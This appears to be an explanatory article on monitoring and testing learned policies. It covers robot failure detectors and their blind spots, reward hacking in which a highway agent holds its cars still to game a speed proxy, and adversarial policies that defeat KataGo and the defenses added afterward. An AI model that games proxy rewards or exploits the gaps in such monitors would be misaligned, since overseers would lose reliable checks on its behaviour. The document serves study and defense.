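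Smoothness measures also don't show which object the robot picks up, so RoboLab logs events such as grasping the wrong object, dropping an object or hitting something with the gripper. NVIDIA describes a run in which a robot had to put all the plastic bottles in a bin. It put in the bottles and an orange, and the run still counted as a success. With the log, a reviewer can go straight to the moment the robot picked up the orange.

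### Can motion quality predict success?

If smooth motion correlated with success, developers could use it to choose policies before running expensive trials. Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a real robot in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*. They trained 281 policies to control an arm with a five-fingered hand, which had to unplug a network cable from one socket and plug it into another. They ran about 1,700 trials in total.

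The researchers also computed 67 measures for each tested policy without using the robot. They played back recorded demonstrations that were not in the policy's training data, had the policy predict the next motion at 50 points in each recording, and examined those predictions. They counted a measure as reliable only if its correlation with success remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures and kept the same sign whichever single policy they left out.

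Five of the 67 measures passed: mean speed, path length, path length relative to the demonstration, jerk, and the strength of oscillations in the path. They passed only for inserting the connector, and only within one family of 21 policies. Their correlations with insertion success ranged from −0.70 to −0.80, so policies that predicted slower, shorter and smoother motion inserted the connector more often. These correlations account for roughly half to two-thirds of the variation in success. The five measures were so closely correlated with each other that Abbas and colleagues treat them as a single smoothness score. SPARC did not pass. Neither did the prediction error on unseen demonstrations, the standard check during training, whose correlation with insertion success was only 0.08.

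Plugging in a connector requires millimeter precision, so it is plausible that insertion fails when a policy's jittery predictions make the hand hover and miss the socket. None of the 67 measures tracked success at grasping. The researchers suggest that grasps fail at first contact, when the fingers move the connector or slip off it, and a recording can't show how the connector would have responded to a different policy. No measure worked across groups that mixed policies using camera images with policies using 3D points.

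In *Motion Smoothness Doesn't Predict Robot Task Success*, a blog post from the software company Voxel51, Sahota scored 127 simulated runs of a robot putting a cube in a bowl, 77 of which succeeded. The smoothest run failed. So did the eighth smoothest, and none of the scoring tool's checks found anything unusual about it. A smoothness score doesn't show whether the arm carried the cube to the right place.

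The title overstates the data. Successful runs were generally smoother, with a median score of 0.17 against 0.38 for failures (lower is smoother). Smoothness therefore helped predict success in this task, but far too weakly to judge a single run. When policies are compared, the smoother one can even succeed less often. Yang and colleagues found that GR00T N1.6 moved more smoothly than π0.5 (−6.87 against −8.34, where higher is smoother) but succeeded in only 7.2% of runs, against 28.0%. On a real arm, Wagh and Rudrasamudram measured almost the same smoothness for a policy that succeeded in 5 of 10 runs and one that succeeded in none.

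Measures of how a robot arm moves are worth reporting even if they don't predict success, though smoothness shouldn't be used as a substitute for success. A person working beside a robot has reason to care whether it hesitates or jerks, even if it always finishes the job, and factory operators care how long each job takes.

Path length and jerk have to be read together with success, because an arm that never moves has zero of both. In RoboEval's block-stacking task, ACT had the shortest paths and the lowest jerk of any policy, but it stacked the blocks in only 18% of its runs. π0.5 stacked them in 40%, with paths more than three times as long.

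Kress-Gazit and colleagues avoided the problem in the energy-bar test by computing smoothness only from successful runs, and found that the second policy moved more smoothly. This comparison can still be misleading if one policy succeeds only from easy starting positions, where smooth motion is also easier. They tested each policy twice from each of the same ten starting positions, so a stricter comparison would use only the positions from which both succeeded.

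## Detectors that flag unusual behavior in robots and retrained agents

Metrics such as path length and jerk reveal only the faults that someone chose to measure. An anomaly detector instead compares a policy or a run with a reference.

### Comparing a new policy with a trusted one

In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt proposed such a comparison as a test for reward hacking. They had trained agents on deliberately flawed proxy rewards and judged the agents by a separate true reward that expressed the real goal. More capable agents, such as those with larger networks or longer training, often earned more proxy reward but less true reward. In one case, the policy controlled some of the cars on a simulated highway. The goal was a short average commute, but the proxy reward was average speed. Larger networks learned to hold their own cars still so that other traffic could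 move faster, and the average commute got longer.

Some of these changes appeared suddenly at a certain level of capability, so tests on weaker agents would have given little warning. The researchers therefore set a task in which a detector receives a trusted policy and an unknown one, and must decide whether the unknown policy is acceptable without seeing its true reward.

Their detectors run the policies and measure how far apart their action probabilities are at each step. One measure is the Hellinger distance:

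H = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the two policies assign to action i. The distance is 0 if the policies behave identically and 1 if they never choose the same action. If the trusted policy brakes 90% of the time and accelerates 10% of the time, while the unknown one brakes and accelerates equally often, H is about 0.32. The other measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares each policy's probabilities with the average of the two. A detector then uses either the mean distance over all steps or the range from smallest to largest.

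The table gives the AUROC of three detectors, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Highway merge, only part of the road counted | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Highway merge, speed instead of commute time | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
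| Epidemic policy, political cost left out | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Every detector did poorly on at least one task. On the epidemic task, the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence was slightly worse than guessing, while the range of the Hellinger distance worked well. A developer who doesn't know how the reward is flawed has no good way to choose a detector. A large distance between two policies also doesn't show which one is better, since a genuine improvement changes the actions too.

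### Checking whether successive plans agree

Monitors for robots usually compare a run, while it is happening, with earlier successful runs. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor based on the way many robot policies plan. The policy predicts a short sequence of movements, the robot carries out the first few, and the policy then makes a new plan from the latest camera images. Each plan overlaps with the one before it, and if the policy is working well, the overlapping parts should mostly agree.

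Suppose a gripper has to pass a bottle and can go around either side. The policy plans six steps, carries out the first two, then plans again, so the old and new plans both cover steps 3 to 6. The numbers are invented and give the gripper's planned distance to the right of the bottle's center line, in centimeters.

| Plan | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old plan | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
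| New plan that agrees | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| New plan that switches sides | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The new plan that agrees with the old one differs from it by 1 cm at every step. The one that switches sides differs by 0, 4, 8 and 12 cm, or 6 cm on average. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) divides this average by the distance the new plan covers, because a small mismatch matters more in slow, precise work. Both new plans cover 6 cm, so their scores are about 0.17 and 1.

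A robot may have a good reason to change its plan once, so Seligmann and colleagues smooth the score over time, giving each new value a weight of 10% and the previous smoothed score a weight of 90%. If the smoothed score starts at 0.17 and the policy then switches sides every time it plans, the score rises to 0.25 after one switch and 0.71 after ten.

Agia and colleagues' version, STAC, compares distributions of plans by drawing a batch each time and measuring the statistical distance between the old batch and the new one. When both ways around the bottle are equally good, two plans from the same policy can differ by chance, but if half of each batch goes left and half goes right, the distance is close to zero. This avoids some false alarms, but a policy that stays evenly split could keep changing direction without increasing the distance.

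STAC adds up the distances over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Summing makes slight, constant jitter detectable, but it also gives a slow run a higher score than a quick one with the same disagreement at each step.

The researchers tested STAC on a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box. They included boxes of unfamiliar sizes, on which the policy succeeded only 41% of the time. Across all boxes, STAC caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 6% of the successful runs. Three other detectors, which compared the robots' observations with those in the reference runs, flagged every run with unfamiliar boxes, including the successful ones.

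### Checking whether the robot makes progress

STAC tends to miss failures in which the robot's plans stay consistent, such as when it stands still or puts an object in the wrong place. Agia and colleagues added a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, to catch these cases. The model receives a description of the task, a video of the run so far, the elapsed time and the time limit, and then classifies the run as failing or not. When GPT-4o received only a single image of the box-closing task instead of a video, it classified every run as a failure.

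In simulated tests designed to produce mostly this kind of failure, STAC caught 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93% but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to respond, which may be acceptable for a robot that has stalled but is too slow for one about to hit something.

The combination, called Sentinel, also ran on a real robot that pushed a chair. In 10 failed and 10 successful runs, STAC caught 8 failures and raised one false alarm. The vision-language model caught 9 failures with no false alarms. Together they caught all 10 with one false alarm, but 10 failures are too few to establish a detection rate near 100%.

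### Setting the alarm threshold

Agia and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from successful runs. This follows conformal prediction, a way of turning past scores into a guarantee about new ones. If a new successful run comes from the same distribution as n earlier ones, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores, so its chance of scoring highest is 1/(n + 1). With the 10 runs available for the chair, even a threshold at the highest earlier score guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most about 9%. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 runs.

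A single threshold for the whole run can be too loose at the start and too strict at the end. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold that varies with time. At each moment, it equals the average score of the successful runs at that point plus a margin. The margin is wide enough that a new successful run should have a chosen probability of staying below the threshold from start to finish.

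FAIL-Detect, a system by Xu and colleagues, learns from successful runs only. In its best version, a network learns to transform the observations from those runs into random noise centered on zero. An unfamiliar observation tends to land far from zero, and its squared distance from zero is the anomaly score. Xu and colleagues compared this score with several others, including STAC and the smoothness measure SPARC. In their simulations, STAC usually raised its alarm only after an average successful run would have finished.

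Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures a detector flags and the share of successes it doesn't flag. The best detector in each setting averaged about 76% on this measure in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic because a user wouldn't know in advance which detector would do best.

### Detectors on unseen tasks

Newer robots often run on vision-language-action models, large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These policies can attempt tasks that were not in their training, so a detector that treats everything unfamiliar as a failure is of little use. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on successful and failed runs, using the policy's internal features, which are the numbers its network computes just before it chooses a movement. The researchers found that when one such policy was failing, its features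 fell in the same region across different tasks.

The simpler of *SAFE*'s two networks averaged an AUROC of 0.81 on tasks it had trained on and 0.78 on unseen ones across four simulated settings. The best older method reached 0.74 on unseen tasks. These figures use the highest score in each run, so an alarm that comes after the robot has dropped the object counts as much as an earlier one.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, applied a stricter test. They used a language model to mark when the failure became apparent in the video of each failed run, and counted only alarms raised by then. They plotted the share of failures caught in time against the false-alarm rate, for false-alarm rates up to 40%, and computed the area under the curve as a percentage of the maximum. They also trained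 their detector, VLA-TuG, on the part of each failed run before the failure.

| Setting | SAFE, trained tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks | VLA-TuG, trained tasks | VLA-TuG, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten long simulated tasks | 75.5 | 34.9 | 75.1 | 47.9 |
| Simulated tasks, new skill | 62.5 | 30.1 | 67.8 | 39.0 |
| Real robot | 44.5 | 25.1 | 47.6 | 25.8 |

Flagging runs at random from the start would score 20 on this scale, so both detectors were only slightly better than chance at warning in time on unseen tasks with a real robot. STAC scored between 17.5 and 36.4 on unseen simulated tasks.

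False-alarm guarantees also weaken on new tasks, because the new runs don't come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Podolinsky and colleagues repeated their calibration test 14 times, sometimes changing the unseen tasks and sometimes only the random seed. With the two older calibration methods, the false-alarm rate on unseen tasks stayed within its target in at most 21% of cases. Their method sets targets for both false alarms and missed failures, and gives no threshold if the calibration data can't support them. It gave no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 cases, depending on the target. In the rest, the false-alarm rate on unseen tasks stayed within its target 40% to 86% of the time.

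Precision is also low when failures are rare, so most flagged runs of a policy that already scores well are likely to be successes.

### When a flagged run is a success

These evaluations count every alarm on a successful run as an error, but some of those runs contain behavior a reviewer would want to find. Xu and colleagues changed the conditions for robots that folded a towel or wiped up a spill, for example by using a green towel when the training data had only white and gray ones. With thresholds set under familiar conditions, some detectors flagged nearly every success. The researchers noticed that many of these successes were slow or jittery and suggested that perhaps they should count as failures.

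Calibrating the threshold on successful runs from the new conditions generally made the detectors more accurate at predicting failure, but it also added slow and jittery motion to the reference for normal behavior. The old threshold would have been better for finding such motion.

The effect depends on how common the habit is in the reference. If 20% of the reference runs contain hesitation and these have the highest anomaly scores, a threshold at the 95th percentile flags only the top quarter of the hesitant runs. If only 2% contained hesitation, the same threshold would flag all of them. A reference of coding runs that passed their tests has the same weakness, because passing doesn't show that the work was efficient.

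The kind of detector also matters. Seligmann and colleagues tested their detectors on two policies across six real-robot tasks, with about 80 runs per policy and task. The detector that measures disagreement between plans worked well when the robot made fast, jerky movements. A second detector, which compares the policy's internal features with those from its training data, was often better at catching endless retries, during which the plans may agree perfectly. Both can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions.

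Combining the two detectors made results more even across tasks, but not always better. The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a detector that catches every failure without a false alarm. When the policy π0.5 stacked or placed blocks with high precision, plan disagreement alone scored 0.95 and the combination 0.81. In a long kitchen task with the same policy, they scored 0.99 and 0.74.

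### Finding the cause of an alarm

An alarm doesn't show whether the policy is at fault. A robot may circle in front of a shelf because it plans badly or because a pallet blocks every route. In *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) separate these cases with a tool called AIProbe. It generates varied test situations and uses a search program to look for any safe sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The search program can use the same actions as the agent but doesn't rely on the agent's policy or its model of the world. AIProbe attributes a failure to the agent if the search finds a solution, and to the environment if no solution exists.

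In one test, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. About 6,800 of the 10,000 situations had no safe route. The standard agent solved all the others, so all its failures came from the environment. Mehta and colleagues then removed the lava from the agent's model of the world, and the damaged agent failed in about 2,100 of the roughly 3,200 solvable situations. A failure count that included the unsolvable situations would have made the standard agent look very poor.

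The results were less clear in a simulation of aircraft collision avoidance. About 9,975 of 10,000 situations had a solution, and the standard agent failed in about 263 of them. Three versions that the researchers had deliberately damaged failed less often, in 96 to 125. AIProbe can therefore attribute a failure to the agent without reliably showing which agent has the worse design.

AIProbe also checks only whether the agent completes the task, so an agent that wanders before reaching the goal passes. The search program's solution would be a poor standard for efficiency because the program looks for any route that works, not the shortest one. In small grids, an exhaustive search for the shortest route could provide a better standard.

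Unusual behavior may also come from faulty hardware. Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, consider agents whose actions sometimes fail to have their normal effect, as when a motor overheats. The policy keeps choosing actions as if nothing had failed, so the run looks strange even though the policy hasn't changed. To help others study the problem, the researchers recorded thousands of runs in seven standard environments, such as Pong and a pole-balancing task, and replaced some of the policy's chosen actions with others.

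Finding a failed action is fairly simple when the policy and environment are deterministic and the record is complete. A simulator computes what each action should have done, and the first mismatch with the record identifies the one that failed. If the policy or the environment involves chance, an odd step may be a fault or just an unlikely outcome, and the diagnosis has to weigh both possibilities.

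## A network controller that slows down on an uncongested line

A computer that sends a large file over the internet has to decide how fast to send it. The data travels in packets, and the receiver acknowledges each one that arrives. Sending too fast makes packets wait in queues or get lost, while sending too slowly wastes capacity. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (Jay, Rotman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Aurora, a small neural network trained to make this decision. Aurora performed well overall but could lower its rate when the line was nearly idle.

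### How Aurora sets its rate

After each short interval, Aurora receives three numbers. The latency gradient shows whether delays are growing or shrinking. The latency ratio is the current average delay divided by the lowest one seen so far, and the sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged. On an idle line, the gradient is close to 0 and both ratios are close to 1. Later researchers studied versions that use the last ten values of each number, for a total of 30 inputs.

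The network's output, a, changes the sending rate. If a is positive, the rate goes up by a factor of 1 + 0.025a. If a is negative, the rate is divided by 1 + 0.025|a|. An output of −1 therefore lowers a rate of 400 packets per second to about 390, and 28 such outputs in a row cut it in half. The reward is:

10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss

Throughput is in packets per second, latency is in seconds, and loss is the share of packets that the receiver doesn't acknowledge. Jay and colleagues trained Aurora on simulated lines of 1.2 to 6 megabits per second. In two-minute tests, it used nearly the full capacity of lines from 1 to 128 megabits per second.

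Suppose a line can carry 500 packets per second with a latency of 0.05 seconds and no loss. Sending 400 packets per second earns a reward of 4,000 − 50 = 3,950. If the controller then outputs −1, the reward falls to about 3,852. The objective penalizes this needless cut by only about 2.5%, whereas a slow win in chess isn't penalized at all. A brief cut of this size would hardly change the average throughput of a two-minute test.

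### Searching for an input that triggers the fault

Carmel and Katz cite *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) for this fault. The paper used formal verification, which doesn't require running the controller on a network. The user specifies a range of allowed inputs and a bad output, and the software either finds an allowed input that produces the bad output or proves that none exists.

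In a simple invented example, a controller has one input x between 0 and 1.2, and its output is 1 − 2 × max(0, x − 0.5). A negative output lowers the rate. The output is 1 when x is at most 0.5 and 2 − 2x when x is larger, so it is negative only when x is above 1. The software would report an input such as 1.1. If x were limited to at most 0.9, the software would prove that the controller never slows down.

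Aurora's network has 48 units. If each has two cases like the one above, there are up to 2^48 combinations, although the software can rule out many of them at once. Checking several steps in a row requires a copy of the network for each step, so computing time rises steeply with the number of steps.

The result depends on the exact behavior being checked for. *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) checked whether Custard, the controller in a 2018 version of Jay and colleagues' paper, could remain forever at a rate far below the line's capacity, and found no such case. But the search covered only situations in which the controller leaves its rate unchanged, so a controller that kept slowing down would have passed.

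Eliyahu and colleagues checked whether Aurora could keep its rate constant forever, or keep lowering it, on an uncongested line. They required every packet to arrive, latency to stay within 1% of its minimum, and the latency gradient to stay close to zero. In sequences of up to ten steps, they found no case in which the rate stayed constant forever. But in a search that took seconds, they found a repeating two-step pattern in which Aurora kept lowering its rate until it reached the minimum.

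The verification software couldn't handle the curved functions in Aurora's original network, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced them with piecewise-linear ones and retrained it. The new network earned similar rewards, but the researchers warn readers to take the negative results "with a grain of salt".

In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up from the same university, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) agree that Aurora can lower its rate under excellent conditions, and they describe a way to calculate a limit on the size of a single cut. But they also prove that the rate must eventually rise if conditions stay excellent. Their proof rules out even two consecutive steps without an increase, which contradicts the endless cuts reported earlier.

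The follow-up doesn't explain the contradiction. The two teams may have checked differently trained networks. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until the copies earned similar rewards, and found that they responded differently to heavy packet loss. Some failed to slow down, but only when the highest recent sending ratio was at least twice the lowest. In others, the failure depended on how high the ratios were. A proof about one copy may therefore not hold for another with a similar score.

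### Learning a rule from labeled actions

Verification can show that a bad action is possible, but not how often it happens. Carmel and Katz counted bad actions in recorded runs and then tried to make them rarer.

The study started with about 22,000 pairs of situation and action recorded while Aurora was training, half desirable and half undesirable. An action was undesirable if Aurora lowered its sending rate even though latency was very low and all ten recent sending ratios were below 1.2.

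An algorithm used these pairs to build a decision tree of yes/no questions about the sending ratios and Aurora's action. The tree classified more than 99.5% of the pairs correctly.

The decision tree was nine questions deep, but two of its paths covered most of the important cases. One classified an action as desirable if Aurora raised its rate. The other classified an action as undesirable if Aurora lowered its rate while four particular sending ratios were below 1.195 and the average of three was below 1.2.

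Finally, Carmel and Katz retrained Aurora with a lower reward whenever the tree classified an action as undesirable. They multiplied positive rewards for these actions by a number between 0 and 1, called the reward modifier. In the earlier example, a modifier of 0.5 reduces the reward after the needless cut from 3,852 to 1,926, while keeping the rate steady still earns 3,950. The cut now earns about half as much as keeping the rate steady, instead of only 2.5% less.

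Negative rewards have to be divided by the modifier. On a line with a latency of half a second, sending 30 packets per second earns 300 − 500 = −200. Multiplying by 0.5 would raise this to −100 and make the bad action more attractive, while dividing by 0.5 lowers it to −400.

Carmel and Katz also applied the method to a controller for traffic lights and to the video game Snake, in which a snake has to eat apples without hitting a wall or its own body.

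| System | Undesirable action | Reduction in frequency | Effect on reward | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Slowing down when latency and loss are low | about 60% | unchanged or higher | up to 38% |
| Traffic lights | Giving empty lanes a green light while others are jammed | 89.4% | higher | about 11% per episode |
| Snake | Turning away from the apple with no obstacle nearby | 93% | about 1.5% lower | about 1% |

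These are relative reductions, so a 60% reduction would lower a frequency of 10% to 4%. Carmel and Katz plot the frequencies but don't state them in the text. They suspect that some of Aurora's needless cuts remained because the original controller made them so often.

The higher rewards suggest that the bad actions had been lowering reward for Aurora and the traffic controller, and that ordinary training had failed to remove them. In Snake, the penalty may have interfered with training, or some of the turns may have been useful. The reductions cover only the penalized behavior, so they don't show whether retraining introduced other unwanted behaviors.

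### Does the tree discover anything?

Carmel and Katz designed their method for an expert who can recognize a bad action but can't write down a general rule for it. But for Aurora, they selected the bad actions with a written rule, and the tree mostly reproduced it. The tree's thresholds of 1.195 and 1.2 come from the researchers' limit of 1.2. The high accuracy shows that the algorithm can recover a known rule, which is much easier than finding an unknown one.

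The rule itself is also questionable. A sending ratio of 1.2 means that the receiver acknowledged only five of every six packets, so about 17% may have been lost, and slowing down could be sensible. Eliyahu and colleagues required a ratio of exactly 1, which makes slowing down much harder to defend. An expert could notice the loose threshold in the tree, but could also have noticed it in the original rule.

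In Snake, Carmel and Katz first noticed the strange turns while examining individual situations and actions, which is a form of trajectory inspection. They then used the tree to help describe the turns, and the penalty made them rarer.

VIPER, a method that Carmel and Katz used for comparison, builds a decision tree that imitates the whole policy and doesn't need labeled actions. The top three levels of its tree for Snake suggested that the snake turns left by default, even when another direction might be better, although deeper levels may contain exceptions. Such trees can be hard to read. VIPER's tree for the traffic lights had 3,139 nodes, compared with 511 for the tree that Carmel and Katz built from labeled actions.

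A better test of the method would have an expert judge individual actions without a written rule, then check whether other people could identify the fault from the resulting tree. Carmel and Katz plan a double-blind trial of both labeling the actions and reading the tree.

### Choosing which runs to watch

People can notice a fault that nobody has described, as in Snake, but only if they see a run that contains it. Several methods therefore select a small set of runs or moments to show them. *REACT* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, HIGHLIGHTS, which picks moments when a small change in the action would strongly affect the total reward. HIGHLIGHTS would probably skip a single needless slowdown by Aurora, because one slowdown barely reduces the total reward.

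REACT instead looks for runs that differ from each other. It begins with random starting positions, usually ten, and runs the policy from each. It then changes and recombines the positions, runs the policy again, and keeps the ten with the highest scores. It usually repeats this for 40 rounds. Similar methods search for environments that make a policy fail, but REACT doesn't use the reward to choose runs.

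Each run's score has two parts. The first is its distance from the most similar path in the set. The second compares two properties of the run with those of the others: the share of all positions it visits, and the policy's certainty, which is the average probability it gave to the actions it chose. The score uses the distance to the closest match:

score = path distance + min √((difference in share visited)² + (difference in certainty)²)

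Suppose a run on a grid of 81 squares visits 24 of them with a certainty of 0.6, and its closest match visits 8 with a certainty of 0.9. The shares of squares visited differ by about 0.20 and the certainties by 0.30, so the second part of the score is about 0.36. If the path distance is 0.20, the total score is 0.56. An exact copy of an existing run would score 0.

REACT is relevant to dithering because low certainty can reveal a policy that wavers between actions. But REACT removes consecutive repeats of the same position before it scores a run, so a long pause doesn't add to the run's length.

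In one test, a policy had learned to cross a grid with holes from a single starting position. It reached the goal from there, but REACT found other starting positions from which it failed. In a second test, Altmann and colleagues compared three policies for a robot arm that had to reach a target. Under the usual starting conditions, the policy with the most training earned the highest reward. REACT selected 30 runs per policy with varied starting positions and targets. In these runs, policies with more training had a lower median reward and a wider spread of rewards. Random starting conditions didn't reveal this difference.

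The researchers suspect that the longer-trained policies had become too specialized. Because REACT favors unusual runs, the lower median doesn't show that those policies would do worse in ordinary use.

Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025) tested REACT further in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, using a measure they call fidelity. It is roughly how far the runs' rewards lie from their average, with longer runs counting more. Higher fidelity means the selected runs have more varied results.

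| Policy | REACT | Random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Grid with holes | 2.13 | 1.49 |
| Robot arm, 50,000 training steps | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Robot arm, 100,000 training steps | 1.37 | 1.68 |
| Robot arm, 150,000 training steps | 0.14 | 0.17 |

REACT did better on the grids and with the least-trained robot policy, but not with the two robot policies that already reached the target reliably. Altmann and colleagues point out that REACT's runs still covered more of the space around the most-trained arm. That could help a viewer notice odd movements, which the fidelity score would not reflect if they didn't affect the reward.

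Neither REACT paper tests whether people find more faults by watching the selected runs. The 2024 paper argues that ten varied runs would let a person assess a policy properly, but its evidence consists of rewards, path lengths and maps of the positions visited. It also cites experiments by Lage and colleagues, who found that one way of selecting examples was more helpful when the domain was unfamiliar. Those experiments compared how well summaries convey a policy's behavior, not how well they help viewers notice its faults. Researchers could test whether REACT helps people notice faults by planting a known fault in a policy and comparing how many people find it in ten REACT runs and in ten random ones.

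## Strong agents beaten by opponents and environments built to defeat them

Red-teaming tries to make the policy fail, whereas REACT only looks for varied runs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, the superhuman Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of their games, although amateurs can beat it.

### Training against a frozen copy

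KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program by having it play against a copy of KataGo that did not learn during the games. The adversary began as a random network and learned only from its own moves, because the goal was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

Like KataGo, the adversary searches through possible continuations before each move. When a program plays against itself, its search can choose moves for both sides in the same way. The adversary plays differently from KataGo, so its search uses KataGo's own network to choose KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore had to be able to run that network on any position, but they did not need to see its weights.

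A random network would lose every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers started the adversary against an early version from KataGo's training and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. Once the adversary could beat the final version, they gradually increased KataGo's search, measured in visits (roughly the number of positions a program examines before each move).

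Training the first adversary took about 20 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two consecutive passes end a game, and under the computer rules KataGo got no points for areas that still contained the adversary's stones. The researchers then patched KataGo to pass only when passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

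They trained a second adversary against the patched KataGo, which took 2,223 processor-days, about 14% of KataGo's training. It found a different weakness, and it also beat the original KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but it isn't a practical fix. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 search visits per move. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. In five positions from games that KataGo lost, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

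A beginner on the research team beat the adversary. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. These results show that the researchers had not simply trained a better Go player.

### How the attack works on the board

Go players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

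The adversary places a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring, fills its liberties, and captures it. KataGo loses so many stones that it can't recover.

A Go expert on the team analyzed one of these games. Before move 10, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90%. The adversary started the small inner group on move 20 and began to encircle KataGo's stones on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that even a player with a few months' experience might find, but it didn't play that move and lost the ring.

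For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that programs like it misjudge groups that loop back on themselves, which are rare in normal play. The researchers tested this with pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The difference hardly affected the true state of the game, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

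### Players who learned the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then carried out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server at the time, a version of KataGo that other people had set up. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. The attack worked against KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used it against several more programs.

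The trained adversary adapted less well than people did. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

### Three defenses and the attacks that got past them

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the attack was under way. According to the project's web page *Early adversarial training*, the May 2023 version beat the original adversary in 94% of games even without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 processor-days. It won 47% of 400 games against the new KataGo at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still captured a ring, but now built it along the side of the board instead of in the corner.

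Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defenses more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One was Wu's method, which they tested in later versions of KataGo that had trained on more of these positions. For another, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo.

For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board in small neighborhoods, which Wu had suggested might make large rings hard to judge.

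The first two defenses worked against the attacks used to train them. The December 2023 version of KataGo never lost to the original adversary, and the program from the ninth round usually beat every earlier adversary. New adversaries won much more often, as shown by these win rates from Tseng and colleagues and the project's page *Positional adversarial training*.

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits | Attack's win rate |
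|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Same adversary | 65,536 | 27% |
| Wu's method, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| | Same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| | Ring, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds made low-compute attacks harder. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% as much compute as the defended program and almost stopped winning at 4,096 visits. The adversary from the last round used 26% and remained effective at much higher visit counts. The vision transformer gave little protection. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The convolutional network is therefore unlikely to be the cause of the vulnerability,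 and Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play training.

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. It then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move. The adversary therefore keeps a group of stones that should have died.

Nearly all the other successful attacks used rings, which differed in size, location or the shape of the stones inside. These differences are unimportant to people defending against the attack. KataGo had learned from training to handle particular examples but not the general pattern. The defended programs would therefore have passed a test that only replayed known attacks, and finding the remaining weakness required a new search.

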